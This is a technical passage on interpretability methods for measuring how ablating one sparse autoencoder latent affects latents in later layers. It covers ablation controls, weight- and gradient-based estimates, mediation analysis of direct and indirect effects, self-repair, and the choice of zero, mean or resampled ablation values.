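The two latents write the same direction and fire on the same tokens with the same strength, so their decoder cosine and co-activation are both 1. But ablating latent *i* has no effect on latent *j*, because the layer 15 MLP takes its input from $u_0$. The feature is present at both layers, but neither latent affects the other. The table compares this case with three others, in which every active latent has strength 1.

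| Relationship | Decoder cosine | Co-activation | Relay effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| the stream carries the feature forward | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| an early token signal drives both latents | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| latent *i* triggers a different feature | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| latent *i* suppresses latent *j* | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Running the model on more unaltered text can't distinguish the first two rows. The general reason, given in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), is that two systems can produce identical observed data and still respond differently to an edit that moves the activations in a direction the data doesn't cover.

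### The procedure

1. Run the model on a text and store the residual stream at layer A and at each later layer of interest. Encode each stream with its own layer's dictionary.
2. At a position where latent *i* is active, change only that latent's contribution: $\tilde x^{A} = x^{A} + (v - z_i^{A})\, d_i^{A}$.
3. Run the remaining layers on the altered stream.
4. Encode the new streams and subtract the stored activations. Keep the result for every downstream latent, at the altered position and at all later ones.
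5. Choose the pairs of latents to report on one set of texts, and estimate their effects on another.

Step 2 leaves the reconstruction error in place. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) subtracts latents from the original stream in this way. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) gets the same result by decoding the latents with and without latent *i* and adding the difference to the original stream. A third option is to run the later layers on two reconstructions, one with the latent and one without. This also isolates the latent's effect, but the later layers may respond differently because they start from $\hat x$ instead of *x*.

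An experimenter who records only the downstream latent with the same index, or only the best match, can't tell a specific effect from a general disturbance. Recording the rest takes little extra work, since one run gives the change in every downstream latent. Later positions matter because attention can carry an effect to another token. Ablating a landmark latent on "Tower" might change a latent for cities a few words later and leave the downstream latents on "Tower" itself almost unchanged. If each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, positions before the ablation can't change, so any difference there points to a bug.

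The downstream dictionary may also miss part of the response. The change in the stream at layer B splits exactly into a part that the latents represent and a part that they don't:

$$\tilde x^{B} - x^{B} = \sum_j (\tilde z_j^{B} - z_j^{B})\, d_j^{B} + (\tilde r^{B} - r^{B}) .$$

If the last term is large, a list of relay effects is incomplete. This is a concern with current dictionaries. On the prompts in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,000 latents left 6 percent of the variance unexplained at layer 0 and 53 percent at layer 22.

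Relay effects are likely to be most informative about early latents. Cho and colleagues ablated latents for single words and found that ablating early latents mainly disrupted later layers, whereas ablating late ones changed the output directly.

### Reporting pre-activations as well

The activation rule can exaggerate a small change in a latent's input, hide a large one, or change the latent's activation when its own input stayed the same. An experimenter can detect all three by also reporting the pre-activation, $a_j$.

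| Activation rule | $a_j$ before and after | $z_j$ before and after |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU with θ = 1 | 1.05, 0.95 | 1.05, 0 |
| JumpReLU with θ = 1 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0, 0 |
| TopK with *k* = 1, while a rival latent falls from 2.0 to 1.8 | 1.90, 1.90 | 0, 1.90 |

The change in pre-activation is also easier to trace to its sources, because it is a dot product, $e_j^{B} \cdot (\tilde x^{B} - x^{B})$. If two sublayers each alter the stream, their contributions add. But pre-activations can't replace activations, because a change that stays below the threshold doesn't affect the dictionary's reconstruction.

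### Selection and controls

Using the same texts to choose the most affected latents and to estimate the effects on them makes those effects look too large. Suppose an ablation has no real effect on any of 16,384 downstream latents, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1. The largest estimate will still be about 0.4, because it is the largest of so many. On new texts, the expected estimate for that same latent is 0. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) avoids this problem in an experiment on Pythia-410M by choosing latents on 18 contexts and testing them on 18 others. Of the 71 latents chosen, 57 were active in the test contexts, so the other 14 couldn't be tested.

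Even a reproducible effect may not be specific to latent *i*, since removing any sizable vector from the stream disturbs later layers. A common control subtracts a random vector of the same length, but this changes the normalization differently from removing the latent's contribution. Suppose the stream has length 10, its component along $d_i$ is 3, and latent *i* contributes a vector of length 3. Removing that contribution leaves a stream of length $\sqrt{100 - 18 + 9} \approx 9.5$, so RMSNorm scales everything else up by about 5 percent. A random vector is nearly orthogonal to the stream, so subtracting one of length 3 gives a length of $\sqrt{100 + 9} \approx 10.4$, and RMSNorm scales everything else down by about 4 percent.

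*Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) raises a related objection. A random direction almost certainly lies away from the region where activations normally vary, so it may disrupt the model more than a decoder direction would. The paper therefore adds a control that keeps the positions and size of the original intervention but uses the decoder direction of another latent in the same dictionary, repeated for 20 such latents. For an ablation this gives

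$$\tilde x^{A} = x^{A} - z_i^{A}\, d_g^{A} ,$$

where *g* is the other latent and both directions have length 1. If latent *g* is inactive, however, this subtracts something that wasn't there. It is fairer to ablate another latent that is active at the same position and contributes a vector of similar length, as Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, do in one of their tests. To match a group of latents, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds other latents in random order until their combined contribution has nearly the same length as the group's.

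Controls should also fire about as often as the latent under test, because frequent latents may matter more in general. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) matched controls on both frequency and average activation. In one task, the prompt assigns labels to groups of words and the model has to give the right label for a new list. Ablating nine latents that were almost always active in this task cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent, while ablating matched control sets of nine left it at 93.6 percent on average over 20 sets. This is strong evidence that the group matters to the task, though not that each of the nine does.

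Bal measures specificity within a single ablation by dividing the change in the intended target by the average absolute change in everything else. A ratio near 1 indicates general damage. For relay effects, the ratio is more meaningful when computed on pre-activations. Most downstream latents are inactive before and after an ablation, so using post-activation values would add thousands of zeros to the average and inflate the ratio.

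### Estimates from weights

A direct measurement takes one run of the later layers for each upstream latent and each text. The cheapest alternative uses only the weights of the two dictionaries. If the skip connection carries the latent's contribution to layer B and no sublayer responds to it, ablation changes the downstream pre-activation by exactly

$$\Delta a_j = -z_i^{A}\, (e_j^{B} \cdot d_i^{A}) .$$

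The couplings that Kaneko and colleagues computed between neighboring layers are products of this kind. Unlike decoder cosines, they have a direction. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) makes this point about latents in a single dictionary, where one latent's effect on another's encoder score generally differs from the reverse effect.

The product fails when the sublayers between A and B do respond. In the common-cause example, it predicts −1, but the true effect is 0. In the third row of the first table, where latent *i* triggers a different feature, it can predict 0 when the true effect is −1. The product can also be large for two latents that are never relevant to the same text.

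Liu and Deng include some of what the product leaves out by passing each decoder direction through the weights that the next layer's attention heads use to compute queries (what a position attends to) and keys (what makes a position receive attention). They use the results to predict which latents steer attention, then test the predictions by ablation. Latents with a predicted role in queries changed the attention pattern more than controls with decoder directions of the same length, with a median ratio of 43 to 2,161 depending on the model and layer. For keys, the median ratio was 9 to 37.

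These ratios come from the prompts that activate each latent most strongly, so typical effects may be smaller. Liu and Deng tested only latents with strong predictions and their controls, so it is unclear how many influential latents the weights miss. They also approximate the model's normalization by normalizing each decoder direction on its own, while the model normalizes the whole stream.

### Estimates from gradients

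Gradients account for the sublayers by measuring how they respond to a very small change. With *K*, the Jacobian from layer A to layer B introduced earlier, the estimate is

$$\Delta a_j \approx -z_i^{A}\; e_j^{B} \cdot (K d_i^{A}) .$$

This gives the right answer in the common-cause example, where *K* sends $u_1$ to zero. Attribution patching uses the same idea to estimate the effects of many patches from one backward pass. One backward pass from latent *j* estimates the effect of every upstream latent on *j*, whereas one ablation measures the effect of a single upstream latent on everything downstream. Gradients therefore save the most computation when only a few downstream latents matter.

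The gradient has to start from the pre-activation, because an inactive latent's activation has a gradient of zero. Upstream latents that don't change also get a score of zero. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, which compares intact prompts with corrupted ones, only about 10,700 to 31,100 of the 425,984 latents in Gemma 2 2B received a nonzero score on a given example.

Gradients give poor estimates of a full ablation's effect when that effect isn't proportional to the effect of a small change. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) illustrates this with a response that levels off, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Moving *x* from 1 to 0 lowers *f* by 0.993, but the slope at *x* = 1 is only 0.034, so a gradient estimate misses almost the entire effect.

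Attention can produce the opposite pattern, in which the effect stays small until the change is large. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a small attention weight α becomes large only after its score rises by about log(1/α), which is 4.6 for α = 0.01. The slope of the attention weight at that point is about 0.01, so a linear estimate predicts that a rise of 4.6 brings the weight to 0.06, when it actually reaches 0.50. If an upstream latent was keeping attention away from some token, a gradient estimate could therefore suggest that removing the latent has little effect.

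How often this matters depends on the model. Across 303 latent ablations in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, the size of the attribution-patching estimate correlated at 0.987 with the size of the measured effect on the output. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.089 in π0.5, a model that controls a robot from images and instructions. That experiment patched ordinary activations instead of SAE latents, so it shows that the linear approximation can fail, but not how often it fails for relay effects.

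Agreement between two gradient-based methods is poor evidence that either is right. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) scored latents of GPT-2 small by their importance for classifying the sentiment of film reviews. For one classifier, scores from three attribution methods correlated at 0.42 to 0.80 with each other, but only at 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of measured steering effects. Part of this gap may instead arise because the methods explained a small classifier trained on the latents, while the interventions measured GPT-2's own preference between "wonderful" and "awful".

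*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a correction based on second derivatives. It also notes that an SAE's activation rule adds its own curvature, but leaves measuring the size of this problem to future work. For now, it is safer to use gradients to shortlist pairs of latents and then test those pairs by ablation. Ablating a random sample of the rejected pairs would also show roughly how many real effects the shortlist misses.

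### Causal maps of a single-cell model

The most extensive measurements of relay effects appear to come from Kendiukhov's two studies of Geneformer, a transformer that reads gene activity in a single cell, with genes as its tokens. Both studies used TopK dictionaries with 4,608 latents at each layer. *Causal Circuit Tracing* ablated 120 latents, 30 at each of four layers, in 200 cells. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) then ablated all 4,065 latents at layer 5 that fired often enough, and measured the responses at layers 6, 11 and 17. It used only 20 cells, all from one laboratory cell line.

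Both studies count a pair of latents as an edge if it passes a rule based on effect size. Let $\bar\Delta_j$ be the average change in latent *j* across cells and $s_j$ its standard deviation. The effect size is Cohen's *d*:

$$d = \frac{\bar\Delta_j}{s_j} .$$

An edge requires |*d*| above 0.5 and a change that has the same sign as its average in more than 70 percent of cells. Kendiukhov calls $s_j$ a pooled standard deviation, but the procedure accumulates only the changes, so $s_j$ appears to be their standard deviation. In that case, *d* measures how consistent an effect is, not how large. A latent that falls by 0.01 on average with a standard deviation of 0.005 has an effect size of −2, while one that falls by 5 on average with a standard deviation of 20 has an effect size of −0.25 and gets no edge.

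The exhaustive study found 1,393,850 edges. Each upstream latent had 343 on average, which is about 2.5 percent of the latents at the three downstream layers. But 72 upstream latents had over 1,000 edges each, and the highest count was 2,138.

With 20 cells, some of these edges could arise by chance. If a latent's changes are normally distributed across cells with a true mean of zero, |*d*| will still exceed 0.5 in about 4 percent of samples of 20 cells, though the sign rule removes some of these cases. But chance doesn't seem to be the main explanation. In the smaller study, which used 200 cells and so was very unlikely to produce chance edges of this kind, 30 latents at layer 5 averaged about 116 edges per downstream layer. The exhaustive study averaged 114. Neither study reports how many edges a random direction of the same length would produce, however, so much of the map could reflect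 general disturbance.

The two studies found nearly the same density of edges per latent and per layer, which also puts the headline comparison in doubt. Kendiukhov describes the exhaustive map as a 27-fold expansion over 52,116 edges from 30 latents. But the earlier paper reports 52,116 edges for 120 latents, and its counts for the separate layers add up to more than three times that total.

The number of edges fell with distance, from about 171 per latent at layer 6 to 109 at layer 11 and 63 at layer 17. The smaller study found a similar decline for layer 5, from 191 to 62. But for latents at layer 15 of Geneformer, the count rose from 279 one layer later to 336 two layers later. In scGPT, another single-cell model, the effects of layer 0 latents stayed roughly level through layer 6 before declining.

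About 80 percent of the edges in the smaller study had a negative *d*, and Kendiukhov calls these inhibitory. The term is confusing, because a negative *d* means that the downstream latent fell when the upstream one was removed, so the upstream latent was supporting it. Kendiukhov interprets the positive edges as release from suppression, but some may be latents that entered the top *k* when others dropped out. Measuring pre-activations would distinguish the two cases.

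*Causal Circuit Tracing* also compares the causal edges with co-occurrence edges, which link latents that are active together more often than chance predicts. Between 91 and 95 percent of the downstream latents with a causal edge also had a co-occurrence edge, and Kendiukhov takes this as validation of both methods. But almost every latent had a co-occurrence edge:

| Layers | Latents with a co-occurrence edge, among all 4,608 | Latents with a co-occurrence edge, among causal targets |
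|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 89.0% | 90.6% |
| 5 to 11 | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| 11 to 17 | 91.3% | 91.7% |

A random set of downstream latents would overlap about as much. The two sets of edges also shared no upstream latents, so the comparison can't show whether co-occurrence predicts which downstream latents an upstream latent affects.

The exhaustive study also ablated related latents together. The joint effect size was 0.74 of the sum of the separate ones for pairs, and 0.59 for groups of three, which Kendiukhov attributes to redundancy. But effect sizes of this kind don't add up even when the underlying changes do. Suppose three ablations each cause a change with mean *m* and spread *s*, varying independently from cell to cell. If the changes simply add, the joint change has mean 3*m* and spread $\sqrt{3}\,s$, so the ratio is

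$$\frac{3m / (\sqrt{3}\, s)}{3m / s} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.58 .$$

For pairs, the same calculation gives 0.71. The reported ratios are very close to these values, so they are little evidence of redundancy. Comparing the average changes themselves would be a better test.

### How much one latent's effects vary with context

The relay effect is an average, so opposite effects in different contexts can cancel. Hoang and colleagues studied how effects vary between contexts, though they measured the model's output instead of downstream latents. They ablated latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using three types of dictionary with about 65,000 latents each, and recorded the change in logits in up to 64 contexts per latent. If $v^{(1)}, \dots, v^{(n)}$ are the directions of these changes, scaled to length 1, their agreement is the average cosine between all pairs:

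$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{a \neq b} v^{(a)} \cdot v^{(b)} .$$

A value of *C* near 1 means that removing the latent shifts the output in the same direction every time. If *C* is low, further tests check for other patterns, such as effects that span only a few directions.

They compared two groups of latents. Value-like latents relate to stored facts, in this case the country a city belongs to. Pointer-like latents are active in nearly all prompts that require a certain operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. The table combines the results for the three types of dictionary and leaves out latents with fewer than eight usable contexts.

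| Pattern of effects on the logits | Value-like latents | Pointer-like latents |
|---|---|---|
| one direction | 25 (0.2%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| a few directions | 2,032 (19.1%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| opposite directions or separate clusters | 26 (0.2%) | 0 |
| diffuse | 2,589 (24.4%) | 74 (31.0%) |
| no pattern supported | 5,960 (56.1%) | 159 (66.5%) |

Hardly any latent in either group had a single consistent effect. This makes sense for pointer-like latents, since copying "apple" and copying "car" have to raise different logits. Value-like latents more often had structured effects, but these usually spanned several directions. For example, removing a latent for France might favor "Japan" in one prompt and "Spanish" in another. The percentages depend on Hoang and colleagues' cutoffs. The largest category contains latents that fit none of their patterns, but this is not evidence that those latents have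 diffuse effects.

These results also don't directly show how much relay effects vary, because logits combine everything that happens after layer 12. For example, a latent involved in copying could activate the same downstream latent in every prompt but change the logits differently each time, because the copied word is different.

*Causal Circuit Tracing* provides more direct evidence. Kendiukhov kept the dictionaries and upstream latents the same but replaced the cells from the single cell line with immune, kidney and lung cells of 88 types. Latents at layer 0 then had an average of 75 edges to layer 5 instead of 236. The effect size between two latents for DNA damage shrank from −3.84 to −1.30. Kendiukhov suggests that the latents, which were selected using the original cell line, are less relevant to other cells. The greater variety of cells could also contribute by increasing the spread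 of the changes, which would shrink *d* even if the average change stayed the same.

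## How much of an effect passes through a particular downstream latent

An upstream latent can strongly affect a downstream latent that has no effect on the output. Suppose that ablating latent *i* at layer A switches off latent *j* at layer B and lowers the model's score for the correct next word by 4. If nothing after layer B uses latent *j*'s direction, the whole drop came through other paths. But the relay effect on latent *j* would be the same if the whole drop had come through latent *j*.

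### Total, direct and indirect effects

An experimenter has to set the two latents independently to separate the routes. Let *Y*(*u*, *m*) be the output, where *u* is 1 if latent *i* keeps its normal value and 0 if the experimenter ablates it. Latent *j* takes its activation from the normal run if *m* is 1 and from the ablated run if *m* is 0.

| Latent *i* | Source of latent *j*'s activation | Output | Example |
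|---|---|---|---|
| normal | normal run | *Y*(1, 1) | 5 |
| normal | ablated run | *Y*(1, 0) | 3 |
| ablated | normal run | *Y*(0, 1) | 4 |
| ablated | ablated run | *Y*(0, 0) | 1 |

Counting a drop as positive, the total effect of the ablation is *T* = *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 0), which is 4 in the example. The direct effect is the drop that remains when latent *j* can't respond, *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 1), which is 1. The indirect effect is the part that passes through latent *j*, and there are two ways to estimate it. The experimenter can restore latent *j* while latent *i* stays ablated, or change only latent *j* in an otherwise normal run:

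$$N_{\text{restore}} = Y(0,1) - Y(0,0), \qquad N_{\text{remove}} = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) .$$

The relay share is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. In the example, it is 75 percent (3/4) when measured by restoring and 50 percent (2/4) when measured by removing.

Each estimate uses an ordinary patch of latent *j* at every position where its activation changed. The normal and ablated runs are the same for every downstream latent, so each additional latent takes only one more run of the later layers per estimate.

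Papers use different names for these quantities. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) call the removal estimate the natural indirect effect and the restoring estimate the pure indirect effect. They note that Judea Pearl, who introduced the term "natural indirect effect" in 2001, used it for what they call the pure indirect effect. Stating which experiment produced a number is therefore clearer than relying on either term.

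A relay share is also unreliable when the total effect is small. If one route lowers the output by 3 and another raises it by 2.9, the total effect is a drop of 0.1, and the two shares are 3,000 and −2,900 percent. Reporting the indirect effect in logits alongside the share avoids this problem. Averaging the effects over all texts before dividing also helps, because it keeps texts with tiny total effects from dominating.

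### The maximum and minimum of two mediators

A mediator is a component through which an effect passes. Suppose that latent *i* acts on the output only through two latents at layer B. Both have activation 1 normally and 0 after the ablation. The relay share of either one depends on how the output combines them:

| Output | Share by restoring one | Share by removing one |
|---|---|---|
| average of the two | 50% | 50% |
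| maximum of the two | 100% | 0% |
| minimum of the two | 0% | 100% |

If the output is the maximum of the two latents, either one is enough. Restoring one brings the output back to 1, and removing one leaves it at 1 because the other is still active. If the output is the minimum, it needs both latents, so restoring only one has no effect, and removing either one eliminates the whole effect.

The shares of the two latents add up to 200 percent in one column and 0 in the other, although together they carry exactly 100 percent of the effect. Averaging the two estimates gives each latent 50 percent, which brings the total to 100 percent. But the average is the same for the maximum and the minimum, so it doesn't show whether the latents can replace each other or depend on each other.

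Shares also don't sum to 100 percent when mediators lie on the same route. If latent *i* acts on a latent at layer 12, which acts on a latent at layer 20, which alone determines the output, each of the two downstream latents has a share of 100 percent by either estimate, and their shares sum to 200 percent. Even at a single layer, the latents' shares can sum to less than 100 percent because some of the effect passes through the dictionary's reconstruction error.

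### Isolating one route with path patching

The relay share counts every route from latent *i* to latent *j*, and every route from latent *j* to the output. Path patching isolates one of them by giving different parts of the model different versions of the same activation. For example, to isolate the route from latent *i* through one attention head to latent *j*, and from there to the output, an experimenter can proceed as follows:

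1. Run the model normally and store the output of every component.
2. Recompute the chosen head with latent *i*'s contribution missing from its input and everything else normal.
3. Add the change in the head's output to the normal stream at layer B, keeping all other components between A and B at their stored outputs, and encode the result to find the new activation of latent *j*.
4. Put this activation into an otherwise normal run and measure the output.

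Path patching can isolate the effect through a chosen head because it changes latent *i* only for that head. Ordinary patching can't, because it changes the latent in the stream, and therefore for every later component that reads it.

The measured effect of an isolated route still depends on the state the experimenter chooses for all the other routes. In the example with the maximum, the route through one latent carries none of the effect if the other latent keeps its normal value, and all of it if the other latent is set to its ablated value.

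### Why restoring and removing disagree

The difference between the two estimates is an interaction term:

$$I = N_{\text{remove}} - N_{\text{restore}} = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) - Y(0,1) + Y(0,0) .$$

In the first example, this term is 5 − 3 − 4 + 1 = −1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive it for activation patching between two prompts. Their mediator is an attention head or an MLP, and the skip connection always provides a route around it. The same algebra applies to latents if we ablate latent *i* instead of changing the prompt.

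They also show what determines the size of the interaction. Let $\delta_j$ be the change in latent *j*'s contribution to the stream at layer B, and $\delta_{\text{rest}}$ the change in everything else there. Then

$$I = \delta_j^{\top} \bar H\, \delta_{\text{rest}} ,$$

where $\bar H$ contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction disappears if either change is zero, or if the later layers respond linearly. Halving both changes cuts the interaction to about a quarter but the indirect effects only to about half, so the two relay shares should agree better for small interventions. Ablating one latent usually alters the stream less than changing the prompt does, so relay shares may disagree less than the results below, but these experiments don't test that.

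Vaidyanathan and colleagues' main case is indirect object identification (IOI), where the model has to complete a sentence like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They used 1,000 pairs of prompts, and the second prompt in each pair had three different names. The table gives effects on the model's preference for the right name, in logits, for four attention heads of GPT-2 small. L9H9 is head 9 of layer 9.

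| Head | Role | Restoring | Removing | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | copies the right name to the output | 2.58 | 0.29 | −2.28 |
| L5H5 | helps detect the repeated name | 0.02 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| L8H6 | keeps later heads from copying the repeated name | −0.02 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| L10H7 | writes against the right name | −1.61 | −1.25 | 0.37 |

L9H9 behaves like a latent in the maximum example. Restoring it alone recovers much of the effect, but removing it loses little. L5H5 behaves like a latent in the minimum example, since restoring it has no effect in a prompt with no repeated name to detect. Among all 144 heads, L9H9 ranks first by restoring and twelfth by removing, while L5H5 ranks nineteenth by restoring and second by removing.

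The two rankings agree less when the prompts differ more. In GPT-2 small, their rank correlation was 0.996 for a grammar task in which the prompts differed by one word. For IOI it was 0.919 when the prompts only swapped the two names, and 0.509 when all the names changed. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation for IOI with all the names changed was only 0.15.

Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from known programs. The interaction was practically zero throughout 99 of 129 such models. A method's success on these compiled models is therefore weak evidence that it can handle the interactions in a trained language model.

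A negative interaction like L9H9's suggests that other components can do the same job, but it doesn't identify them. Three heads that earlier work had labeled as backups for the main name-copying heads also had negative interactions, yet the effect of removing them hardly changed when the main heads were also removed. Another backup, L10H2, had an interaction of only −0.07, but the effect of removing it rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the main heads were removed.

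The effects of single heads also don't predict the effects of groups. Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the known IOI circuit lowered the preference for the correct name by 4.75, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raised the preference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact and lowered it by 1.08 when the circuit's outputs were replaced.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues don't offer an estimate free of these interactions. Ranking heads only by the restoring effect would leave out eight of the nine heads that help detect the repeated name, and fully controlling for interactions would require testing every combination of components. They recommend treating the interaction as a finding in itself. For a relay share, this means reporting both estimates, since their difference shows how much latent *j*'s role depends on the rest of the model.

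### Self-repair

Later components sometimes change in a way that offsets an ablation, which is known as self-repair. In 2023, *The Hydra Effect* examined self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The experimenters gave the model 1,209 prompts that asked for a fact, and replaced one attention layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts.

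For each layer, they compared the total effect of this ablation on the score of the model's top answer with a strict form of direct effect, measured with every other component held at its normal output. They expected the total effect to be at least as large, because later layers also lose the ablated layer's output, but it was smaller for most layers and prompts.

After the ablation, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and late MLPs that normally lower the score of the top answer lowered it less. Around the middle layers, these changes together made up for about 70 percent of the loss. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between a layer's direct effect and the later compensation explained 92 percent of the variance.

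The same paper describes two models in which ablating a component *x* has no total effect. Let the output be *y* = *x* + *f*, where *x* normally equals *u*. In one model, *f* is always −*x*, so a later component cancels *x* and *y* is always 0. In the other, *f* is 0 normally and *u* when *x* is ablated, so *y* is always *u*. The component *x* matters to the normal output only in the second model.

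In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied individual attention heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most models. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. For example, if a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, later changes have restored 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. In some cases it was larger than the direct effect, so replacing the head's output improved the prediction.

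Some of this repair needs no later attention head or MLP. Removing a head's output often shortens the stream, so the normalization before the logits enlarges what remains, as in the earlier RMSNorm examples. If *S* and *S*′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE} .$$

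Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head lowers the divisor slightly, so that *S*/*S*′ = 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the smaller divisor offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that, on the tokens where a head's direct effect was largest, normalization restored about 30 percent of that effect on average. They consider this estimate rough, partly because they had to cap extreme values.

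Much of the remaining repair came from a small number of MLP neurons. Many of these normally counteracted the head's contribution and did so less when the head was removed. In Llama-7B, the most important neuron made up for at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. But the important neurons varied from token to token. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined.

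Both studies measured how much layers, heads or neurons contribute to the logits, and *The Hydra Effect* lists the same question about features as open. A downstream latent could recover in a similar way if a sublayer between A and B restores the direction that the ablation removed. Its relay effect would then be small even if it normally depends on the upstream latent.

### Repair as a response to the size of the intervention

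*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that much of the response called "repair" comes from connections that are already active in the normal run, rather than from later components that detect a loss and switch on. The paper studied four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judging whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner with the opposite truth value that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which the paper calls the core, carried 53 to 57 percent of the total effect on the verdict.

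They then set the core neurons to various values and measured what later components contributed to the right verdict. If a core neuron has activation *a* on the statement and *a*′ on its partner, with midpoint *m*, then setting it to *v* gives the dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a} .$$

The dose is 1 in the normal run, 0 at the midpoint, and −1 when the neuron takes its partner's activation. For *a* = 4 and *a*′ = 2, common ablations could give these doses:

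| Replacement | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 1 |
| activation from another, similar statement | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| average over the dataset | 2.8 | −0.2 |
| zero | 0 | −3 |

Setting the neuron to zero here pushes it well past the value it would have for the opposite answer, which does more than remove the difference between true and false. Using the average comes close to removing the difference in this pair, but if *a* and *a*′ were almost equal, even a small distance from their midpoint would be large relative to the difference between them.

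Between −1 and 1, the contribution *E* of a later component was close to a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda .$$

If *b* = −0.5 and γ = −1, the component works against the right verdict by 1.5 in the normal run and by 0.5 at dose 0, but supports it by 0.5 at dose −1. An experimenter who compared only the normal run and dose 0 would see a repair of 1.0, although the component's sensitivity to the core never changed.

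Of 81 later components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, so they offset the ablation. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the response at two other doses, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. This makes a sudden switch unlikely for most of these components, though other smooth curves might also fit.

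A backup that is inactive in the normal run can still fit this account. With *b* = 1 and γ = −1, a component contributes nothing at dose 1 and one unit at dose 0. The experimenter therefore can't use the line to tell components that oppose the core from those that replace it without also looking at the starting value. In both cases, the ablation understates the core's contribution.

Ahmad and colleagues' evidence is narrower than their claim that this mechanism explains self-repair in general. In their main experiments, they tested one task at one answer position and chose components for their connection to words about truth and falsity. On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same law. Normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the response they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda found. This may be because moving a neuron toward its partner's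 activation doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream.

### Zero, mean and resampled values

A relay share requires only one choice of replacement value, for the upstream latent, since latent *j* takes its activations from the two runs. But this choice can change which components seem to matter. Consider three components that each take one of two values, with equal probability:

- P is 9 or 11, and the output includes P itself.
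- Q is −2 or 2, and the output includes Q itself.
- R is −1 or 1, and the output includes three times its absolute value.

The table gives the average size of the change in the output after each ablation. Resampling draws the replacement at random from the component's two values.

| Replacement | P | Q | R | Most important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 10 | 2 | 3 | P |
| mean | 1 | 2 | 3 | R |
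| resampled | 1 | 2 | 0 | Q |

Setting P to zero makes it look important because doing so removes a large constant that the rest of the model can depend on. Replacing P with its mean keeps that constant. But the mean of R is 0, a value R never takes, and the output responds strongly to it. Resampling uses only values that R does take, and these all have the same effect on the output.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways an ablation can harm a model's predictions. It can remove information about the input (deletion) or insert misleading information (spoofing). To minimize spoofing, they propose replacing a component's output with the constant that harms the predictions least. They compare ablation methods on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Their reference is counterfactual ablation,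 which takes the replacement output from a run on the same sentence with different names.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal effect as a share of this effect |
|---|---|---|
| zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| resampled | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |

The last column is the median over components. For a typical component, setting the output to zero did about nine times as much damage as replacing it with the optimal constant, even though both remove all information about the input. The rank correlations compare each method only with counterfactual ablation, so they don't show how well zero and mean ablation agree with each other. Counterfactual ablation isn't a ground truth either, since the changed sentence still shares information with the original.

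The choice of replacement value doesn't always matter. *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the same MLP in GPT-2 small ranked first for factual recall with zero, mean and swapped values. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), results from the three standard replacements differed by at most seven points when the experimenters removed a circuit. But when they kept the circuit and replaced everything else, the model's prediction survived in 33 percent of cases with zeros and 3 percent with resampled values. Zeros also removed components that opposed the prediction, so the higher survival rate was not evidence for the circuit.

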